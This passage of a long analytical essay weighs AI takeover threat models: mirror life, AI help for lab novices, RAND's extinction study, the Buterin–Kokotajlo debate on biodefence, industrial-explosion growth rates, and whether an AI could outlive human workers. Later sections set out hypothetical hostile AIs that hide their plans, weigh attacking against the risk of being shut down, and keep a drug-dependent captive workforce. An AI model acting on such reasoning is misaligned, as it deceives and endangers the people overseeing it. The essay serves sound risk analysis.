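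In a commentary published with the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for laws requiring companies that make genetic material to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Much of this screening is voluntary. Yudkowsky's mail-order route to nanotechnology relies on the same kind of company, so better screening might also make it harder.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, are the biological danger that most resembles nanotechnology. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also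 fail to detect it.

In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. Several of them had previously considered creating it a long-term goal. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they estimated that it was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances and a lot of money.

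In July 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, followed up the warning with a strategy for stopping anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* calls prevention the only reliable defence. The usual approach, watching a technology develop and then managing its harms, would fail because it might already be too late after the first successful experiment. The strategy recommends working openly with rival powers, especially China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

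No mirror bacterium exists yet, so nobody has observed how one would behave. British scientific advisers said its reversed molecules might help it avoid immune systems but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. If the warning about mirror life is right, such a bacterium, once created, could do enormous damage without any further invention. But even if AI made the work of creating one ten times faster, as Amodei guesses it might for biology in general, a decade of research would still take a year.

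### Beginners in the laboratory

Anyone planning to use biology also needs someone to do the laboratory work. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill people learn by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people who lack that knowledge.

In a randomised trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

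Nine successes are too few to show much. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The forecasters and biology experts surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* had expected a much clearer benefit, with 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it finishing.

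AI helped beginners far more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A lack of hands-on skill explains only part of what held people back in the laboratory.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the laboratory participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. On one of the main tasks, only 29 of the 77 people with AI tried a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The AI had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate how often other novices would succeed with a workable plan, because the people who found one may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, these findings are a reason not to treat the 2025 result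 as a lasting limit.

The trial is also a better guide to the danger from people misusing AI than to an AI takeover. A superintelligence with money could employ experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills. It might also use an automated laboratory. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes one in Shanghai that turns plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. But people built it, prepared and restocked its chemicals, and dealt with some of its breakdowns. The demonstrations also didn't involve living cells or animals. An AI could therefore get around a lack of manual skill fairly soon, but it would still depend on people who might notice what it was doing.

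### Could AI cause extinction?

In 2025, a RAND team studied the most extreme version of the second claim. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. It started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. It then tried to disprove that hypothesis using three familiar dangers.

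| Route | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Some people would survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off |
| Pandemic | Plausibly | Isolated communities would escape infection |
| Climate change | Not through carbon dioxide, but possibly through much stronger greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make huge amounts without international monitors stopping it |

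The team thought a few thousand survivors could be enough for humanity to recover. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

The team also found that to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and keep operating without human support. It would need to operate without support because it would still have to find survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it. Someone might even unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements.

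None of the three routes involves nanotechnology. If the team is right about pandemics, extinction might not require a self-copying machine. It would still require an AI that could manage without people, and no such AI exists, so the study is weaker evidence for a sudden catastrophe than for an eventual one.

A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the fourth condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an AI that had already taken control could make people do most of the work and would be in no hurry. This is a good reply if the AI gains control by some other means, but not if it hopes to gain control through the pandemic itself.

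### Both sides get the technology

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the AI 2027 scenario has offensive capabilities advance quickly while defences stay the same. He expects superintelligence to arrive later than it does in the scenario, but sets that disagreement aside. He argues that a world able to cure cancer and ageing by 2029 would not be helpless against a disease in 2030.

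Many of the defences he has in mind are already in development. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in buildings. Automatic tests could tell people within hours that they were infected, and other equipment could look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment. Buterin guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, prompt isolation threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system by half as much again:

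4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects about 15 others on average if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.83, so each case would lead to less than one new case on average and the outbreak would die out.

That calculation assumes that the defences are nearly everywhere. If half of infections would happen in places without them, each measles case would still lead to about eight more. To bring that below one, the defences would have to cover the places where about 99% of transmission would happen. For a disease where each case infects three people instead of 15, 71% would be enough. Buterin answers that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and lamps in buildings.

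He thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous even with these defences, but that a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. He also lists three conditions: local authorities must run their own security, the hostile AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking them, and it must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants defences. He believes advanced AI would eventually favour defenders in computer security, because developers could use it to find flaws in their software before releasing it. Personal AIs could also warn people when someone was manipulating them.

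His case is weakest for mirror life. He admits that the measures against disease don't cover it, but thinks the way to defend against it is intuitively clearer. The view in RAND's strategy is nearly the opposite. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports a warning that mirror bacteria could spread faster than society could develop and supply countermeasures.

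### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo replied that he would agree with Buterin if a trustworthy superintelligence were competing with the hostile ones, but there isn't one in AI 2027. He imagines the leading companies buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, after which nearly all new technology comes from AIs working towards the same hostile goals. Those AIs could fund many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that would stop them.

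Abram Demski made much the same point in the discussion. If some defensive technology would prevent the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it, or produce a poor version. Demski added that having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems by similar methods on similar data.

Some defence projects already depend partly on the leading AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems a sensible use of the companies' money and expertise, but a laboratory that relied on their most advanced AIs would have a serious problem if those AIs were secretly hostile.

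The participants disagreed about how much a rival AI would help if it was somewhat behind. Kokotajlo feared that a six-month lag would be fatal, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one had missed. Davidson answered that six months mattered much less if both sides needed years to build physical infrastructure. Davidson's argument is better as long as factories are the bottleneck, and it means that slow construction would help defenders who were behind in research. Lukas Finnveden worried that several hostile AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains.

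Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that defences arrive on time even when nobody sabotages them. He asked why companies hadn't built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. The example shows that a possible defence may still not exist when people need it, though governments might move faster than those companies did if the world were already frightened of AI.

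Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving an attack and winning a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and its people from disease, but still lose to an army of robots built in America and China. If so, good biological defences could prevent extinction, at least for a time, without preventing a takeover.

### The larger leap

Defending against a pandemic that kills a great many people is probably more work than causing one. An attacker can start from existing organisms and needs to succeed only once. Defenders don't need to discover much, since filters, lamps and tests already exist, but they need to get them into homes, schools and workplaces all over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting slow adoption apply to these products as much as to any other. Making and installing them everywhere within two or three years would be a leap in manufacturing and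 organisation.

To gain lasting control, an AI would need a workforce of machines as well as a deadly disease, because a disease can't repair power stations or make computer chips. Its opponents would need only to keep enough people alive and organised to resist. A pandemic alone is therefore a poor replacement for nanotechnology in a takeover story, because Yudkowsky's self-copying machines were supposed to both kill people and do the physical work.

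Timing makes this harder for the AI. If it attacked soon after becoming superintelligent, people would have had little time to build defences, but the AI would still depend on human workers. If it waited for robots to replace them, people would have years to build defences with the same new technology. Buterin is right that AI 2027 has to account for those years. Kokotajlo's answer depends on politics rather than biology, because people would have to trust hostile AIs with nearly all research and production until about 2030. That could happen without a sudden breakthrough in biotechnology, but the AI would still need enough robots by then to run an economy.

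## How fast robots and factories could multiply

An AI that needed robots to replace its human workers would have to wait for an industrial explosion, the feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) roughly estimated how fast this loop could run. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but it would need years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design. AI algorithms also double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots probably take one to four years.

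### Human workers, robot factories and nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. It begins with AI directing human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch and advise them. This requires no robots, so it could start soonest. They guess that good advice would double each worker's output, that better-run companies would triple it again, and that people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers:

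2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round down to about 10

Even a tenfold increase in output looks too high, because ten times as many cars would need roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, and mills and power stations can't raise their output that far just because their staff work better. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader also doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, arguing that many office workers would rather live on benefits than take factory jobs.

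Next, robots take over all the physical work, including making more robots. A group of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the group as a whole could reproduce without any robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could then double in about a year, although the most recent doubling took six years.

Nanotechnology comes last. Smaller things are quicker to build, so the number of tiny machines might eventually double in days or weeks. This would be a technological leap, and another reader thought it might come first. If a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory within a few days, it would have little use for large robots. The speed of ordinary factories matters most if developing nanotechnology takes years.

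### Two ways to reach one year

One of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

doubling time = value of buildings and equipment / value they add in a year

In 2022 US manufacturing used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, so the doubling time is 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. (The appendix gives both totals in billions, and its summary table prints this ratio and the next one upside down, but the results follow from the correct versions.)

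Human labour makes up about half the cost of producing equipment, and robots would have to replace it. Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than make up for this. They also suppose that superhuman management would make each factory two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time down to a year or less. Without that assumption, it stays near two years. The calculation covers only manufacturing, but factories also depend on mines, roads and power stations.

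The other estimate asks how long a robot would take to earn what it cost:

doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work in a year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with an excellent AI controlling it, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

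This estimate is too short because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will make robots for years. An economy that doubles every year can't spread the cost of its factories over a decade. Suppose the factory accounts for $10,000 of the robot's cost and would normally pay for itself over ten years. If it has to pay for itself in one year, its share rises to $100,000, the robot costs $190,000, and earning that takes nearly ten months. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would raise the cost much further. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

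Both methods rely on AI making production about twice as efficient, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate is about one year in the main text, but the appendix ends by suggesting a few years, so "one to a few years" seems a fair summary.

### Learning curves and fruit flies

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. According to figures Davidson and Hadshar collected, production must double between 1 and 10 times to halve the cost of chemicals, 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, and about 3 times for the economy as a whole. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the time it takes the number of robots to double also halves. Davidson and Hadshar expect this doubling time to halve after every one to five doublings.

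The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that later ones shorten smoothly.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost never falls | 12 months | 10 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 17 hours | 2 years |

Learning makes a big difference over ten doublings but a much smaller one at the start. In the row with three doublings, the first three doublings take more than half of the 4.4 years.

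The bottom row also shows where the method breaks down, since nobody knows how to build a factory in 17 hours. Davidson and Hadshar extend the curve further, to the 100 trillion humanoid robots that they calculate 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. That is a billion times as many as people had made when they wrote. With that many robots, their slowest learning rate gives a doubling time of a few days, the middle one a few hours and the fastest less than a second. They acknowledge that learning rates might be lower for other equipment than for robots. This is a serious problem because making robots depends on steelmaking and construction, which are already too large to get a billion times more practice.

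In *The Industrial Explosion*, the figure of 0.2 doublings to halve the cost of computer chips isn't comparable with the other figures, because it comes from a paper that counts doublings of research effort instead of chips. One reader pointed out that chip costs fall by about 20% to 30% each time production doubles, so halving them takes roughly two doublings.

A superintelligence might learn more from each robot it builds than people do. If it learned ten times as much, it would have learned as much as people who had built ten times as many. This head start of a little over three doublings would help most in the early years.

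To estimate the eventual limit, Davidson and Hadshar look at animals. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Machines might do better, since evolution doesn't find the fastest possible design. But the animal rates could also be too optimistic, because a fly larva eats fruit that already contains the sugars and proteins it needs, while robots and factories would have to mine ore, purify silicon and build power grids. A robot factory could also multiply quickly if someone else supplied it with finished motors and chips.

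### An economy of 402 industries

Calculating how fast a whole economy could copy itself requires a list of what every industry needs. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An entry for aluminium, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining go into making it. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

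Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all human work, but allows no other new technology. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that would grow fastest if they reinvested everything they made. Their output would double about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

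Robots are a small part of the cost of expanding production. If a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But the economy can't double in six weeks, because the robot also needs tools, buildings, materials and electricity. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would not significantly affect growth. But according to the detailed figures in his longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the same rise would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if factories keep their present hours.

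The series also shows how the result changes as the assumptions become more realistic. Each row below adds one cost or delay to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time if factories run day and night but stop for maintenance | Doubling time if factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| The economy must build its robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
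| Mining becomes twice as expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Buildings take six months to enter service, and equipment one month | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Shortages of raw materials would slow growth but not stop it. Mining is only about 1% of output, and copper, the metal most likely to become a problem, can be replaced by aluminium in most electrical uses. But Binder expects an economy that grew severalfold to use up the cheap oil reserves. If it switched to solar and nuclear power at today's costs, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

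Chips may be a bigger obstacle. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the most advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they might slow everything else down, if not at the first doubling then by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could spend much more on them. But he had not studied the problem in detail, and spending more may not speed up the production of a complicated machine that only a few people know how to make.

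The calculation depends most on the assumption that AI can do everything, though Binder argues that a few exceptions would not change much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if people can learn the remaining task and get to where it needs doing. Vasco Grilo, who shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little information about how likely it is. His comment is fair because the calculation shows how fast a fully automated economy could grow without estimating when AI will be able to run one.

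### The slow first doubling

Today's economy is also badly suited to copying itself, because it produces many restaurant meals and haircuts but few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly that mix could change if AI had just become able to do all the work and nobody's living standards were allowed to fall.

Machinery and metal production could double within months, because rapid growth needs far more of both than the economy now makes. Electricity production would take much longer to double, because the industry is already large and expanding it takes a great deal of equipment. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy. If half of all output went into investment and new equipment took six months to enter service, energy output would double in 4.3 years, then again in another 2.3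 years.

Spending more money would not speed up growth much. In a simpler version of the model, spending 13% of national output on the automated economy doubles total output in about five years, while spending only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The automated part grows exponentially, so even a tiny initial investment needs only a few extra doublings to catch up. Tearing down shops and houses to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

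The transition could be faster if companies had already built many robots before AI could do everything, or slower if investors hesitated or the first automated building sites had problems. People would also see the factories going up during these years and could still object to them.

### Old steel mills and thin solar panels

Cheap robot labour would make some old methods attractive again. In an example from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers used less machinery per ton of steel than a 2017 mill with five. An automated economy could return to the older design and staff it with robots. It could also do without offices and would have little reason to build machines that last thirty years, since an economy doubling every year would grow a billionfold in that time. Binder estimates that such changes combined would give a doubling time of four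 to eight months without any new inventions.

Binder expects less from better management than Davidson and Hadshar do, and far less than a tripling of output. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others gets about 50% more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between the best plants and the worst, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

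The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting for new equipment. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has a single industry:

growth rate = growth rate without delay × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Here e is about 2.718. The table applies the formula to equipment that takes six months to enter service.

| Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|
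| 12 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 month | 3.4 months |
| 1 week | 2 months |

Machines that could otherwise double in a week would therefore take two months. To cut that to weeks, an AI would have to speed up construction and delivery as well as improve the machines.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar design that might achieve this, at least for energy. Epoch AI singled out the design as a rare example of the research it wanted. The calculation starts with how long a panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. If that takes ten days, solar power can't double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limits growth. Today's silicon panels take about a year, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors.

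Binder's solar panel would last only one year. It is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples, with two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a micrometre thick. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After accounting for the main delays and the energy used to build the factories, the system could double every 16 days at best. That figure ranges from 9 to 23 days across the four versions he considers.

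These are lower limits for the energy system, not forecasts for the economy. Nobody has deployed this type of solar cell on a large scale, and one catalyst in the batteries has run for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. With today's production methods, even free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because the economy would still need steel and machine tools to grow. Binder suspects that robots and chips may be harder to speed up than energy.

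A reader of the third part suggested shrinking the factories instead. Many machining processes run about five times faster when everything is a fifth of the usual size, and the reader estimated that a miniature economy could double in five weeks. It would then build full-size machines. The reader acknowledged that furnaces and electric motors don't shrink as well, and nobody has tested the idea with a complete set of machines.

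### From 16,000 robots to 10 million

All these calculations begin with an AI that can already do every physical job. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI start from the factories and suppliers that exist now. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. The trend may not last, because it began from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The mature robotic arm industry makes about 570,000 arms a year, and its production had been doubling only every eight years.

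Suppose the goal is 10 million humanoids a year. That is 625 times the 2025 figure, and 2 multiplied by itself 9.3 times is about 625. The time needed is therefore:

- 9.3 × 6 months = 4.6 years, which means around 2030
- 9.3 × 12 months = 9.3 years, which means around 2035

Even at 10 million robots a year, the robot workforce would be small at first. If production then doubled every year, it would take about another seven years to make a billion robots.

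A sudden breakthrough in what robots can do would bring money and urgency, so Denain and Rivière looked at how fast production grew during wars. The table converts their annual growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
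| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | Almost no growth | 5 months |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | Almost no growth | 16 months |

None of them doubled in less than five months. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so companies might try harder. But a government at war can order a car company to make aircraft, as the American government did.

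New factories also take time. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, but comparable projects outside China usually take two years or more. Western companies can sometimes convert an old car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's largest, with roughly 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These numbers are large for one industry but small for a country like China or the United States.

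Precision gears are the tightest constraint. An electric motor spins quickly but weakly, so each major joint needs a "reducer", a set of gears that trades speed for strength. A typical humanoid in the study has six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind a year and about 2 million of the second. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoids got all of them. Robots with very agile hands might need several times as many reducers.

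Gear makers can expand, though. They have to work to within thousandths of a millimetre, but they don't need the ultra-clean rooms of a chip factory. Denain and Rivière think a rush of demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030. If the rush began at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck.

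### Why the estimates differ

The three studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they start from different situations.

| Study | Who runs industry | New technology | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | AI and robots | Improves with practice, ending in nanotechnology | Doubling in about a year at first, eventually in days or weeks |
| Binder | AI and robots | None, apart from what automation itself needs | About four years for the first doubling and two for the second, with later ones approaching one year each |
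| Denain and Rivière | People | Robots become much more useful | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which are the focus of the other two studies. They expect such robots to matter only after the first few waves of production. Where the studies overlap, they roughly agree. Binder's model has about 20 million robots four years after full automation, which Denain and Rivière's higher range would also allow if production kept growing. AI 2027 seems optimistic by comparison, since its robot economy becomes able to double in a year as soon as about twelve months after superintelligence arrives.

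Without a technological leap, then, physical industry can grow fast only on a scale of years. An economy that doubles every year grows by 1.3% in a week, 6% in a month and 41% in six months. Even with Binder's fastest existing methods, which double output every four months, it would grow by only 19% in a month. To win within weeks, an AI would have to use existing factories and weapons or invent something that multiplied much faster.

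Over several years, the same growth could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival, and it can use that capacity to build drones without recruiting workers. However, a rival that anticipated this could attack the factories or build its own.

Whether this would count as a fast takeoff depends on the definition. If energy is a good guide to total output and the rest of the world keeps pace, output on Binder's path doubles within a four-year period well before it doubles within a single year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. It is just fast enough to count as fast by Davidson's, because the doubling time falls by a factor of 4.4, from 19 years to 4.3.

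## Whether an AI could survive without human workers

Those years of construction matter because an AI that needs people to run power stations and chip factories has a reason not to kill them. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks when that reason would disappear. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if, were all humans to die suddenly, the AIs could still make copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to keep the power on and maintain the buildings, and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from the wafers.

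To do all this, an AI would need robots already in place as well as the knowledge. It might understand power stations perfectly and still lose its electricity if nobody had put robots in them before the people died.

### Killing everyone as a form of suicide

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cited AI's dependence on human workers in response to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. Heninger argues that both sides can lose a war, and that an AI that killed everyone in a world like ours would probably lose too. The electricity grid has many parts that break, and people make and fit the replacements. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the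 world. Much of the knowledge is tacit, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might work all this out for itself, but says that it could not be sure without trying, and that if it killed everyone first, its survival would depend on untested skills. Robots with perfect hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

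If the AI first practised making chips or running its own power grid, people would be more likely to notice. Such practice is much easier to detect than a superintelligence's lies about its goals, which may be very hard to detect. The AI could instead enslave the engineers or persuade them to help until it had learned their skills. But it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people, in many countries, which is harder to get than that of a small, well-chosen group.

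An AI might also not care whether it survives. Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone, though he doesn't rule out an AI killing both humanity and itself.

A commenter complained that Heninger lists the AI's problems without trying to solve them from the AI's point of view, and so misses some obvious partial solutions. The commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

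Heninger's argument shows that an early attack would be risky for an AI, but the AI might still attack if waiting looked worse. Suppose it has a 40% chance of surviving if it kills everyone now, and could certainly manage without people in ten years. If it runs a 5% risk each year of being caught and shut down, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so waiting is the better choice. If the yearly risk is 15%, that chance falls to about 20%, and attacking now is better. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an AI's need for workers protects people best when the AI expects to go undetected.

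### Why a pandemic would not do

Yudkowsky agrees with Heninger that the AI would need its own means of production first. The subject came up in the comments on titotal's second essay on nanotechnology, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. A commenter had suggested that Yudkowsky stop talking about the strength of diamond and ask people to imagine ten new pandemics a month, because they would find that easier to believe.

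Yudkowsky answered that pandemics could not replace nanotechnology in his argument, because until an AI can do the work of the people who keep its computers running, it makes no sense for it to kill them. His example was algae, which are already solar-powered factories that copy themselves. An AI might alter them to build enough computing machinery to run it after everyone had died. He also worried that talk of pandemics would make people think of films in which the heroes beat the disease and then hunt down the AI's hidden base.

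Later in the same discussion, however, Yudkowsky took a less demanding position. Another commenter thought ordinary robots might be enough to keep an AI going. Yudkowsky said that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with the robots that existed then, but he expected that a superintelligence could. If he is right, even the AI's survival doesn't strictly require molecular nanotechnology. He didn't explain how the AI would rebuild the economy or how long it would take.

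### Living on scrap

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed answer in the comments on his essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He imagined that everyone had died, leaving one AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes pointed out that clumsy, fingerless robots built by students for $20,000 could already vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control.

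Another commenter objected that the grid would collapse within days and that generators would break within weeks or months. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for that reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could keep one running with car batteries and other common parts. The commenter then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

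How much time the AI had would depend on which of its equipment failed first.

| Equipment | How long it might last without people |
|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Days, according to Byrnes's critic |
| Chips | Five to seven years (AI Impacts) or decades with careful use (Byrnes) |
| Solar panels | About 30 years (Byrnes) |

The two figures for chips may be compatible. Companies often retire a chip because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but an AI that couldn't get newer ones would keep using the old one. Byrnes also expects the AI to keep its chips cool and free of dust.

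One solar panel is too few to run a data-centre chip day and night. A chip that draws 700 watts uses 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day, while a 400-watt panel that gets the equivalent of four hours of full sun produces 1.6. Each chip would therefore need ten or eleven panels, as well as batteries. An AI could find that many panels on a few roofs. It matters more whether a mind like von Neumann's would fit on one chip. If the AI needed a thousand chips working closely together, it would need over 10,000 panels and most of a functioning data centre to run at all.

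Two robots are also too few. Suppose each works for a week on average before it breaks down, and the other then takes a day to repair it. The second robot has about a 13% chance of breaking during that day, which would leave nothing to repair either one. On average, both would be broken after about a month. A few hundred robots would be much safer as long as spare parts lasted, and Byrnes expects that an AI would in practice have many robots in different places.

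Existing chips would give the AI time to learn to make new ones. Byrnes thinks it could use a far simpler process than today's, because the chip industry has designed its supply chain to be cheap rather than simple. Electron-beam machines can draw finer patterns than the ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips, and they are much easier to build. They are also very slow, so no company would use them for mass production, but an AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them.

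This is a plausible way for an AI to survive if it can run on very little hardware and already has plenty of robots. Nearly everyone would also have to be dead or helpless, because even a few survivors with rifles could badly damage solar panels and clumsy robots.

### A captive workforce

An AI could instead spare the people it needed. A commenter in the discussion with Yudkowsky described a hypothetical pandemic and a drug that holds off the disease without curing it. The AI would supply the drug only to a small workforce of people unlikely to cause problems, and everyone else would die. The workers would maintain the AI's hardware and start building the machines that would replace them.

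This avoids the problem of robot hands, and the workers would already have the tacit knowledge. But the AI might need a large workforce. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. Forty million is only about 0.5% of humanity, so an AI could in theory kill everyone else. However, it would have to spare the right people, in the right mines, ports and factories, and keep them fed and supplied with the drug while world trade collapsed.

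The workers would also know what the AI had done. Many might obey out of fear, but a chip engineer can ruin months of production with one wrong setting. That gives the engineer a good deal of power over an AI that doesn't know the right setting.

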